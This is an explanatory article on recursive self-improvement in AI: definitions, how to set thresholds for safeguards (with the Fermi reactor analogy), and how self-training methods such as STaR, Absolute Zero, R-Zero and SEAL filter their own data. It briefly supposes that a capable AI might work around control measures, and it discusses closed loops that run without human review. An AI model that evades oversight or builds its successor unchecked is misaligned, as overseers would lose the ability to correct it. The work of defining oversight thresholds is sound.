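# Thresholds for recursive self-improvement: how to tell an AI system that improves itself from one that is widely used

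## What recursive self-improvement is and what a threshold is for

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then contributes more to the next round. The AI involved is mostly large language models, programs that learn from a very large collection of examples to produce text and computer code, such as Anthropic's Claude and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. These models have been helping their makers for some years. People disagree about when this help becomes RSI and how anyone would know. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reported that AI companies define the term differently, with some counting any feedback from AI into the improvement of models and others counting only full autonomy.

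The question became pressing in 2026 because AI companies began to announce progress towards RSI. In September, Anthropic said Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development under human supervision, and OpenAI said it had developed an automated "research intern". In the same month, several heads of AI companies joined a call to slow the technology down.

### Good's argument and the origin of the term

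The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that once people had a machine that was "good enough", they could set it to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. The version that everyone quotes is in Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that later writers usually date to 1965. It runs as follows:

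1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He favoured building it, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building it early.

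Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 4 does not follow from step 3 without a further premise, although Good thought the explosion would come "unquestionably". The philosopher David Chalmers later named this premise the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence yields a proportionate gain in the intelligence of the systems one can design. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes how this might fail. In many computing problems, each further gain in performance takes exponentially more work, so an amount of work *w* yields an improvement of only log *w*. With 1,000 units of work, the improvement is about 6.908 units. Adding those units to the original 1,000 raises the improvement only to about 6.915, so the system does improve itself, but by almost nothing. On the other side, Yudkowsky, who expects a fast explosion, pointed out that large gains in ability did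 not take exponentially longer to arrive in human evolution, and that people have never been able to use their discoveries to build themselves faster or larger brains, as an AI could. Neither consideration settles the question, which Yudkowsky presented as an open problem.

A second gap matters more for setting a threshold. Good's later argument starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, so it doesn't cover a company whose models write most of the code while people still choose the research questions. The 1959 wording fits that case better, but it gives no way to measure "good enough".

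The term "recursive self-improvement" came later than the argument. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) includes a chronology of terms, in which the earliest entry for the phrase is *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a paper published in 2007 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. The phrase is probably at least five years older. Yudkowsky (2006) said in a mailing list reply that he had written the paper in 2002, and the abstract he circulated for it already describes the advantages of artificial minds "with respect to recursive self-improvement". The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber makes a rival claim, more about the idea than the phrase. Schmidhuber (2017) calls Good's remarks informal and his own 1987 diploma thesis the first concrete design of a recursively self-improving AI. The design applied genetic programming, a method that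 breeds computer programs by variation and selection, to itself.

*Recursive self improvement*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, uses "recursive" for an agent that improves its ability to make improvements, and so gains more from each step than from the one before, rather than simply making one improvement after another. The entry describes these gains as exponential, which again assumes that returns do not shrink. It also held that neural networks, the technology underneath every current language model, would have more difficulty improving themselves than a "seed AI", Yudkowsky's term for a system designed from the start to rewrite itself. The present argument is nonetheless about neural networks. The loop now runs through a company, where one model helps people and other programs make the next, so no model needs to edit its own workings.

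### How developers make a model, and where AI can replace a person

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Only training changes the weights, so they stay the same however often people use the model.

Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model predicts what comes next at each point in an enormous collection of text and code. After each batch of predictions, a training program adjusts the model's weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. With many repetitions, the model becomes able to continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not yet reliably do what a user asks.

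In the next step, fine-tuning, the developers train the same model on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically requests paired with good answers. People used to write most of these examples by hand, but an existing model can write them instead. It can also rewrite or filter the text for pre-training.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task instead of copying an answer, an evaluator scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For mathematics and programming, the evaluator can be another program that checks the final answer or runs the code. This variant is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits it with many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics, but doubts that those gains carry over to work that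 no program can score. At this stage, AI can take over two human jobs. It can invent practice problems by the thousand, and it can judge answers where no automatic check exists.

The developers then evaluate the model. They test it on problems that they kept out of its training, compare it with earlier models, look for dangerous abilities and decide whether to release it. AI judges do some of the scoring here as well. To measure how often its coding agent succeeded at what users had asked, Anthropic had a Claude model rate the sessions.

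All four stages depend on work that is not specific to any of them. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* divides this work into engineering (writing code, building infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results). AI has taken over much of the engineering but less of the research. Anthropic attributes to Claude more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude agents had designed every experiment in a project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Anthropic says the remaining gap is judgement in choosing goals.

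Replacing a person at one of these points does not necessarily speed up the whole process by the same amount. Once Claude was producing most of the code at Anthropic, human review became the new bottleneck. A single replacement is also not enough to make the process recursive. The resulting model must be better at the work that went into making it, or able to take over more of that work.

### What makes a threshold usable

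A threshold is a condition, stated in advance, that calls for a specified response once it is met, such as stronger safeguards, an outside review or a pause in development. Anthropic writes that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Milder measures need the same terms, because a threshold without them is only a forecast about a milestone.

Yudkowsky gives a good example of a threshold from physics. In 1942 Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks, in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. Whether its reaction would sustain itself depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that result from the fissions one neutron causes. A reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. Fermi had calculated that the pile would pass that point between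 the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, so the team put in rods that absorb neutrons before it could. They then drew a rod out in small steps and watched the neutron level rise and settle after each one. After the last step, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level kept rising, doubling every two minutes, until they shut the pile down after twenty-eight minutes.

Fermi's threshold had the properties one would want in a threshold for RSI. He could observe it, because instruments recorded the neutron level throughout. It also left him time to act, though by a narrow margin that he knew about. About 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, from the breakdown of fission products, and *k* exceeded 1 only because of them. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and fourteen doublings would have taken under two seconds instead of twenty-eight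 minutes. Finally, ordinary operation did not cross the threshold. Neutrons were splitting atoms and releasing more neutrons long before the 57th layer, so a rule to stop at the first such event would have prevented the experiment.

Yudkowsky offers the pile as an illustration and disclaims any argument by analogy. With AI each of the requirements is harder to meet.

Recursive self-improvement is hard to observe because a few companies hold most of the evidence. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, assessed Anthropic's progress in November 2026, and Salvaggio reports that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying that it might help competitors. Even insiders may lack a good way to measure progress. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this figure almost certainly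 overstates the gain in productivity. A usable threshold therefore has to specify a quantity that someone other than the developer can check, and how to check it.

Timing is harder still, because people have to notice that a condition holds, agree that it does, and carry out the response before the response stops working. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the general point that control depends on recognising a dangerous process while people can still intervene effectively. A threshold set at the point where an AI designs and builds its successor without human help is easy to understand, but by then people would no longer be involved in the work they might have wanted to slow down.

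A lower threshold causes more false alarms. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people have for years used each generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. That practice would have met a threshold of "AI contributes to the making of AI", and a pause tied to it would have come years too soon. People also start to ignore warnings triggered by routine programming. It is therefore hard to make a warning both early and specific. Fermi could do both because he understood uranium well enough to calculate the threshold, but nobody has a comparable theory of machine intelligence. Yudkowsky adds a more fundamental difference, which is that a capable AI might work around an obstacle, while a heap of bricks won't try to push the control rod back out.

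### What proposed thresholds look at

Without anything like *k*, people who propose thresholds for RSI look at things that should accompany it. One is whether people or AI systems wrote the examples and practice tasks used to train a model. Another is where the objectives come from, from the reward in a single training run to the choice of what a laboratory investigates next. A third is how much AI is used, measured in users, hours or the share of work that passes through it. The last is the speed of progress compared with a stated earlier period. METR's November assessment found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled.

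Data and objectives are appealing criteria because a model could influence its successor through them, use because it is easy to count, and speed because it is the effect that makes people worry about RSI. But none of these always accompanies the others or RSI itself, and this is clearest for the amount of use.

If a developer releases a finished model and trains it no further, its weights will be the same after a year, even if a billion people use it. Salvaggio describes today's AI agents as many instances "running on the same training", and adding instances does not alter that training. The developer might collect the conversations and train a new model on them, but that is a separate act that can be checked for separately. Use on this scale may still call for safeguards. Sienicki and Sienicki note that quite limited systems can be hard to control when enough people deploy them, and Anthropic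 expects major changes in the world even if models never get better than they are now. Those would be effects of wide use, and a threshold for RSI should not be used to detect them.

Suppose the same developer has a newer model that it has not released. The model has no outside users, but a few hundred of the developer's researchers use it to write training code, invent practice tasks and pick the next experiment, so it may be shaping its successor every day. Something similar has happened at Anthropic, which used Claude Mythos Preview internally before releasing it. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about the effect, and the median respondent put their output at around four times what it would have been without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and people tend to overrate such gains. But even a much smaller gain would have contributed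 to the work of a company that builds models, and it could not be measured by counting public users.

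## Choosing a definition of self-improvement

Suppose a company's model writes ten thousand programming problems, each with a proposed solution. A test suite that the company's engineers wrote runs the solutions and throws out every problem whose solution fails. The engineers train the next model on the remaining problems, and it is better at programming than the first.

Two people can agree on all the facts about an AI system and still disagree about whether it is recursively self-improving, because they define the term differently. Anyone who has to judge whether a threshold has been crossed should settle on a definition before looking at the evidence. Otherwise, a company could use a broad definition with investors and a narrow one when a regulator asks whether it should have paused.

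### How much of the work AI has to do

Some companies count any feedback from AI into model development as self-improvement. This definition is easy to apply, but every leading developer probably meets it already. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) describes AI-written training data and AI judges as standard building blocks for frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

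Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, also use a broad sense of self-improvement in *From AGI to ASI*. They discuss four routes by which AI might get from human level to superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than large organisations of people: scaling up human-level systems, finding new technical paradigms, combining many AI systems into a collective, and recursive improvement. Recursive improvement, in their view, can take many forms, including an AI that selects or creates better training data for the next generation, which they think is plausibly happening already. The broad sense suits a forecast of growth because, if AI speeds up research that yields more and better AI, the growth rate could rise whether the AI contributed data or designs. The collective is a separate route because a thousand agents may together solve a problem that none could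 solve alone, without any of them improving. But the routes can run in parallel, and a collective that does AI research could also be a case of recursive improvement.

Anthropic's definition is much narrower. Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) quotes it as an "AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Read strictly, it defines an ability, so a company could have such a system and never let it build a successor. It also excludes a company where AI does nearly all the development but people still correct the design. In its June essay, Anthropic used "full recursive self-improvement" for systems that build their own successors, which suggests that something less might count as partial. Anyone basing a threshold on this definition has to decide whether a system must have used the ability or only have it.

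Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, named the two ends of this range in his personal newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in November 2026. Weak recursion is when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Railways carried the equipment for laying more railways, and programmers use software to write software. Strong recursion is when a technology can plan and develop its successor by itself. As far as Ball knows, this has never happened. Even people don't do it, because they pass on knowledge to their children but don't design better brains for them.

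Ball thinks that handing control of AI development to AI would be a bad idea, and he supports laws against it. He objects when people see weak recursion and conclude that strong recursion has begun. He finds ample evidence of weak recursion at OpenAI and Anthropic but almost none of strong recursion, partly because he suspects that people still specify the tasks on which the models improve. He thinks weak recursion could still bring faster progress over the next year or so than anyone has yet seen, and make the leading systems more dangerous in fields such as chemistry and cryptography. He therefore wants outside evaluators inside the largest companies, but he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, because the companies' safety work also depends on AI. Ball's employer would benefit if regulators accepted the distinction between weak and strong recursion, which is a reason to examine it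 carefully but not to reject it.

The distinction is sound, but it leaves a wide gap between the two cases. If AI did 95% of the work on a new model while people chose the goal and corrected the plan, the recursion would not be strong, but the process would still be very different from a railway carrying rails. Sienicki and Sienicki use the term "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for this middle ground, when AI systems do much of the work of generating, evaluating and implementing successive improvements with limited human direction. Anyone who uses the term must specify how much people are involved and at which points.

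*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 AI researchers to describe the same range in three phases. AI first speeds up the work of people who oversee it. Then it becomes a collaborator, posing research problems and making design decisions while people guide the high-level goals. In the last phase, it carries out whole research cycles, and the results improve when people stop overseeing the work. This last condition is more practical than "autonomous" because a company could test it by running the same project with and without human oversight.

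In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, RAND, an American policy research organisation, describes RSI broadly, as AI systems contributing to their own improvement (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). It sorts the relevant activities into a taxonomy instead of giving a single verdict. It finds that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no system disclosed so far sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. A company can therefore fit the broad description even if its systems do neither. The taxonomy shows which kinds of activity a company has automated, but someone still has to decide which kinds call for a response.

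### What has to change

A chatbot that corrects a mistake in its answer has improved the answer, but the next user gets the same chatbot. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls this local improvement, and uses "persistent adaptation" for changes the system keeps for later use. Recursive development goes further, because the system changes the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit its future changes.

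*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) uses φ for the process by which a system improves. A robot that practises grasping may drop fewer objects every week while φ stays the same from one round to the next, so that φ(*t*+1) = φ(*t*). The paper uses the term RSI only when the system also revises φ. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) gives examples of what such a revision could change: the objective, the update rule, the training configuration, the curriculum or the criterion for selecting results. The system must also retain the revision for later rounds, because otherwise it has only run its existing mechanism again.

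According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), an assessor should ask whether a retained modification changes how the next improvement comes about. This criterion is close to the older sense of the term, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Yudkowsky.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed how researchers use the many terms that begin with "self-". They collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and classified them by what the system improves:

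- Its behaviour in use (393 papers). The system revises its answers, for example, or edits its own tools and memory.
- Its training (340 papers). The system produces data or rewards that update its weights.
- Its evaluator (318 papers). The system strengthens the judges, tests or rubrics that decide what counts as better.
- AI research itself (139 papers). The system proposes hypotheses, runs experiments or discovers algorithms.

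The other 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The second axis is who validates the improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, a program or another model generates the validation signal, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies changes without human review. Nearly all of the papers have a human on the loop.

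Chen and colleagues use these axes to separate bounded self-refinement from open-ended RSI. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, and its progress converges. In open-ended RSI, the system also modifies the criteria or the machinery of improvement, and no fixed external standard remains. Jonathan Zittrain, a legal scholar and computer scientist, told the Harvard Gazette that if people also ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better", its descendants may be quite different after a few generations.

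This distinction is independent of Ball's. An AI that designs and trains its successors without help, but always against the same benchmark, shows strong recursion that is still bounded. If a company lets an AI rewrite the grading rubric every month and a manager approves each version, the evaluator is no longer fixed, but the recursion is weak. It isn't clear how the survey would classify the second case, because Chen and colleagues also describe open-ended RSI as closed loops that modify their own evaluators, and a loop that needs a manager's approval is not closed. An assessor does better to record separately whether the evaluator changed and whether a person approved the change.

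The survey has other limits. Companies choose what they publish, so its count of papers is weak evidence of how common closed loops are inside companies. The two axes also take the objective as given, and they do not follow a single system over time. A system that improved its answers, then its evaluator and then its research methods would appear in three separate places. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both omissions. The second is serious for anyone interested in RSI, because "recursive" refers to that kind of sequence.

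*The Last AI Built by Humans* proposes a scale that does describe a progression. The paper is a preprint of 10 September 2026 from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, the scale has five levels of autonomy. At the first, an AI carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. It then begins to choose how to upgrade itself. At later levels, it determines what new information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after deployment. At the fifth, it keeps refining the methods for improving AI. Improvements count only if they outlast a single task and successor systems inherit them.

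*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on agents that act in physical settings, suggests how developers might use the scale. It places its own system at the first three levels and makes no claim to the fifth. It also calls a gain self-improvement only when the gain is measured against a parallel control version. This condition is necessary because the scale's levels describe what a system does on its own, not how good the evidence is that doing so makes it better. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, raised a different difficulty in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*. The paper describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious "last" model that people built. A threshold based on the scale would have to specify a level.

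None of these definitions requires the revised method to be an improvement. A model could rewrite its own curriculum and then learn more slowly. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) therefore defines recursive gain as helping to create a successor that needs less work for a similar further improvement, or that improves more with equal resources and information. The paper uses the term RSI only when these gains persist over a series of systems, each of which helps to build the next. Experts also differ most on this point. The 25 researchers Field interviewed accepted that AI can improve AI development, but 16 expressed scepticism at some point about whether the improvements compound.

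### What counts as the "self"

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. When a company automates part of its development, it replaces human judgement on one task with a signal from a program or model. Something has to generate that signal, and something has to change it when it stops being useful. He argues that a model cannot at present generate signals of the same quality for every layer of its own architecture. He also expects that the tasks a fully enclosed system selects would converge and its output would degrade into noise, like the feedback when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker.

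Salvaggio's doubt is strongest if the self is a single model that changes its own weights. Very little of what people call RSI would fit that description. A model that trains its successor changes a different set of weights, and many systems that researchers call self-improving change no weights. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* includes the example of AIDE², in which an outer agent rewrites the harness of an inner research agent and keeps the changes that survive tests on held-out problems. A harness is everything around a model that turns it into an agent, such as its instructions, tools and memory.

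Sienicki and Sienicki reply that recursive improvement can involve a system of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, as long as each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for further improvement. It does not require one AI to rewrite itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) takes the same approach in a mathematical model of an entire AI research and development system. The model includes AI capability, the gain in research productivity from a rise in capability, and the delay before that gain arrives. None of these quantities depends on whether a part of the system improves itself or another part.

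The reply is convincing, because people outside a company face the same risks whichever set of weights changed. But if the self is a company's whole research operation, it includes the staff and the budget. A company that hires two hundred researchers and buys more chips has also increased its capacity to improve, possibly without any contribution from AI. Anyone who draws the boundary this widely therefore has to ask how much of the gain came through AI. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that growing participation by AI is not enough to demonstrate a sustained process, and that a change to one component does not necessarily improve the system's general ability to do research.

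Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, sets a far more demanding condition. He told Live Science that a system cannot recursively self-improve unless it can also enhance its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. Chips and electricity limit how far a software loop can go, but they don't prevent it from starting. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware has increased the computing power a dollar buys by a factor of about 1.5 a year, while better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about three. An AI that sped up only the algorithms would still speed up a large part of the progress. Bentley is more convincing when he says that AI would have to carry out the necessary research autonomously, which is much harder than refining its performance in response to feedback.

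### The practice problems under each definition

The company with the ten thousand programming problems meets some of these definitions and fails others:

| Definition | Does the example count? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Any feedback from AI into model development | Yes | The model's problems went into its successor's training |
| Recursive improvement as Genewein and colleagues use the term | Yes | AI created better training data for the next generation |
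| Weak recursion | Yes, if the problems were a key input | The old model helped to produce a better one |
| Strong recursion, or Anthropic's definition | No | Engineers planned the work and trained the model |
| The two conditions of Sarma and colleagues | Neither | The model set no research agenda and designed no successor |
| Open-ended RSI in the survey by Chen and colleagues | No, it is bounded self-refinement with a human on the loop | The test suite is fixed, and people decide what to train |
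| The five-level scale | Level 1 | The model carried out a procedure that engineers designed |
| Revision of the improvement process | No | The company can repeat the same procedure next time |
| Continuing recursive gain | Unknown | Nobody has yet seen what the new model adds to the next round |
| A model that changes its own weights | No | The engineers trained the next model |

Small changes to the example would change these verdicts. If the model also chose which programming skills to practise, it would start to move up the five-level scale. If it rewrote the test suite and the company kept the new version, it would have revised the process, because the suite is the criterion for selecting problems. The engineers might barely notice, since they would still start every training run. If an AI agent instead took over the engineers' work but left the test suite alone, the company would look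 far more automated. That might close the loop, but the evaluator would be as fixed as before.

The "unknown" in the table is the most important entry. Suppose the new model writes the next batch of problems, and training on them produces a larger gain for the same amount of computing. The better model has then made the next improvement easier, even though the written procedure hasn't changed and someone looking only for revisions to it would find none. If the second batch is no better than the first, the company has a useful source of training data but no evidence of recursion. The first round is identical in both cases, so examining it alone can't distinguish them.

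### A definition for a threshold

A workable definition for a threshold lies between the broad definitions, which would trigger safeguards too early, and strong recursion, which would trigger them too late. It requires that AI contribute to an improvement the developer keeps, and that the improved AI then contribute more to the next round of improvement. The definition should cover the developer's whole research operation, so that a company cannot avoid it by training a new model instead of altering an old one. The assessor then has to separate AI's contribution from the effects of extra staff and computing power.

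The assessment should record separately who approves the changes. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Krystal Jackson, who directs AI security research at the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, also covers two questions: how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement (RSI), and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Stronger safeguards could be justified even for a system that does not meet the definition of RSI. For example, a closed loop that follows a fixed procedure may never produce a recursive gain, but it could still introduce a dangerous fault that nobody reviews.

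A definition this specific will miss some cases. The researchers in Field's interviews disagreed about which thresholds should prompt government involvement, and he notes that a more precise threshold is easier to enforce but fits an uncertain risk less well. The two-part definition also takes time to apply. A single training run cannot satisfy it, because the assessor has to compare the new model's contribution to the second round with the old model's contribution to the first.

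## Checking where the training data come from

An assessor can reasonably start with the training data, because every round of development needs some and a developer can record who or what wrote them. How much the assessor can conclude from AI-written data depends on how many of the decisions the model made and what checked its work.

### How a model trains on its own answers

A model can learn from its own answers in four steps:

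1. The developer gives the model a set of problems, and the model writes one or more answers to each.
2. A filter keeps some of the answers and discards the rest.
3. The training program adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the ones that passed.
4. The updated model attempts the problems again, and the cycle repeats.

The improvement comes from filtering the model's outputs before training on them. With filtering, the model learns to give on the first attempt answers it used to reach only occasionally, whereas training on everything it wrote would mostly teach it to continue as before.

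An early example is the Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced in *STaR* (2022). They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. After seeing ten worked examples, the model wrote a short explanation and an answer for each question. The researchers kept the explanations that ended in the right answer. When an answer was wrong, they gave the model the right one, asked for an explanation that led to it, and treated that explanation as if it had been written without the hint. They trained the original model on both kinds of explanation, then had the newly trained model write a new set. The final model scored 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J trained to answer without explanations and 73.0% for a model thirty times its size.

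People supplied every question in this experiment and the answer key used to filter the model's explanations. Some poor explanations passed the filter, because a random guess among five options is right a fifth of the time. Without the hints, progress also stops once the model solves no new problems, because failed attempts add nothing to the training data.

Developers can hand over more than the answers. It helps to separate four degrees:

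- The model writes answers to problems that people wrote, as in STaR.
- The model writes the problems as well.
- The model chooses which data to train on.
- The model decides when to update its weights and how, for example how large each adjustment should be.

All four need some kind of filter, and the quality of the filter matters more than one might expect.

### How good the filter has to be

Suppose a model is right 30% of the time and writes 100 answers, so 30 are right and 70 are wrong. The share of correct examples in the training data then depends on what the filter lets through:

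| Filter | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Perfect checker | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Checker that passes all right answers and 10% of wrong ones | 30 | 7 | 81% |
| Self-judge that passes 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones | 27 | 35 | 44% |

The self-judge passes nine out of ten right answers, but more than half of the answers it keeps are wrong. How much filtering improves the data depends on the ratio between the pass rates for right and wrong answers. Before filtering, the odds that an answer is right are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The self-judge passes right answers 1.8 times as often as wrong ones, which raises the odds to 0.77, so 44% of the answers it keeps are right. A judge that passed both at the same rate would shrink the data set without raising the share of right answers.

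The same filter also does worse on harder problems. If the model is right only 5% of the time, 34% of the answers kept by the checker that passes 10% of wrong answers are correct, instead of 81%. For the self-judge, the figure is 9%. On easy problems that the model gets right 90% of the time, even the self-judge's kept answers are 94% correct. A developer who measures a filter on easy problems may therefore think it works much better than it does on problems at the edge of the model's ability, where there is most to learn.

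These sums assume the self-judge is equally likely to miss any mistake. But a model that makes a mistake because it has learned something false will probably miss that mistake when it marks the answer. Chen and colleagues describe research in which a reward based on the model's confidence favoured the mistakes it was most confident about.

One survey ranks the available checks by how reliable they are. Proof checkers rank highest. They work only for formal proofs, and accept one only if every step follows from the rules. Tests and compilers come next. They are reliable but incomplete, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Learned judges, which are models that grade answers, rank below them. In a well-known measurement they agree with people about 80% of the time, but they tend to give higher scores to long answers and to their own. If a model is trained hard enough to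 raise a learned judge's scores, the real quality of its answers rises for a while and then falls. Self-assessment, such as using the model's confidence or the agreement among several of its answers, ranks lowest, but it takes the fewest resources and works for almost any question.

Chen and colleagues observe that the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement come where the checks are best, although they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law. One experiment they describe tested the weakest kind of check, a model's own criticism. Models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information, and the amount of new content in each revision fell by 55%. Adding a single outside check in the third round made the amount of new content rise again. No weights changed in this experiment, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

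### Models that write their own problems

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had one model both propose programming tasks and solve them. The model writes a short Python program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The training system then hides one of these three parts, and the model has to recover it by predicting the output, finding an input that would produce it, or writing the program from examples of what it does. Python rejects any program that crashes, uses forbidden packages or gives different outputs when run twice, and it also marks the answers.

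A reward encourages the model to propose useful tasks rather than trivial ones. If the model solves a task in a fraction *r* of its attempts, its reward for proposing that task is 1 − *r*, or zero if *r* is 0 or 1. A task it solves in two attempts out of ten gives a reward of 0.8. The reward is highest for tasks that the model can only just solve, although Zhao and colleagues explain it as favouring moderate difficulty.

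The practice tasks began with a single program that returned its input unchanged. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average across coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best competing model of the same size, trained on 57,000 human-curated problems, averaged 48.6. The gain was larger in mathematics (from 23.9 to 39.1) than in coding (from 56.6 to 61.6), although every practice task was about code. A 3-billion-parameter version gained 5.7 points and a 14-billion-parameter version gained 13.2.

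The "zero" in the title refers only to this last stage of training. The model had already gone through ordinary pre-training, and the researchers had designed the three kinds of task, the reward and the checks. The gains also depended heavily on what the model already knew. Llama 3.1, a model of similar size from another developer, gained only 3.2 points with the same method, compared with 4.5 from a method that used human mathematics problems.

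Python cannot mark a mathematics question written in ordinary language, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a vote. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes questions, and another copy, the Solver, answers each question ten times. The Solver's most common answer becomes the label, which training treats as correct. If a share *p* of the ten answers match the label, the Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, before a deduction for repetitive questions. This reward is highest when half the answers match the label and zero when all of them do. The Solver then trains on the questions for which three to seven answers matched the label.

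Agreement among the Solver's answers is a much weaker check than running Python. If the Solver makes the same mistake in seven out of ten attempts, that mistake becomes the label, and training on it makes the Solver more likely to repeat it.

The method nevertheless worked for a while. Over three rounds, a 4-billion-weight model raised its average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1 or 49.9 (the paper gives both figures). Training on human-written problems with known answers gave 50.6. When the Solver practised on questions from an untrained Challenger, the average reached only 45.0, so training the Challenger to write better questions did help.

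To check the labels, Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions after each round and treated the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o as correct. By this measure, 79% of the labels were correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions also got harder, with the first-round Solver scoring 59% on the first round's questions but 47% on the third round's. The filtering arithmetic predicts that the data will get worse as the problems get harder. A separate check, with Google's Gemini as the judge, found that only 71%, 56% and 49% of the labels were correct. Some of the gap between the two checks may come from the samples, but it is a good reason to have people mark at least part of any audit.

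In one of the paper's comparisons, the Solver's benchmark score rose 5.5 points in the first round, 0.4 in the second and 0.7 in the third, then fell 2.6 in the fourth. A much smaller model, with 0.6 billion weights, scored highest after one round. When Huang and colleagues had one model play both roles, it also peaked after the first round, and by round three only about a third of its labels were correct.

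Bad labels don't fully explain the decline. The smallest model began to decline when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-weight model was still improving when 49% of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on data it wrote itself also makes its output less varied, a problem researchers call model collapse.

### Models that choose their data and training settings

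In both of these systems, the researchers fixed the rule for choosing training examples. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which the model makes part of that choice. Given something new to learn, the model writes a "self-edit", which contains training data and sometimes training settings. A copy of the model trains on the self-edit and takes a test. The system rewards self-edits that lead to better results, so the model gradually learns to write data that helps it learn.

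In one experiment, a model read a passage, wrote statements that followed from it, trained on them, and then answered questions without seeing the passage. It answered 33.5% of the questions correctly after training on the passage alone. Adding statements it wrote before it had practiced writing such statements raised the score to 39.7%, and adding those it wrote after two rounds of practice raised it to 47.0%. Statements by GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, gave 46.3%. The difference between 39.7% and 47.0% is particularly useful because the same model wrote the statements in both cases, and only its skill at writing them had changed.

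The other experiment let a small model choose settings as well. For puzzles made of coloured grids, it chose from a menu of ways to vary the examples, such as rotating or flipping them, and set the learning rate and the number of training passes. Practice raised the share of successful self-edits from 20% to 72.5%, while the best settings people had found gave 100%. The test had only eight puzzles, with five self-edits each, so 72.5% means 29 successes out of 40, and the researchers had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings.

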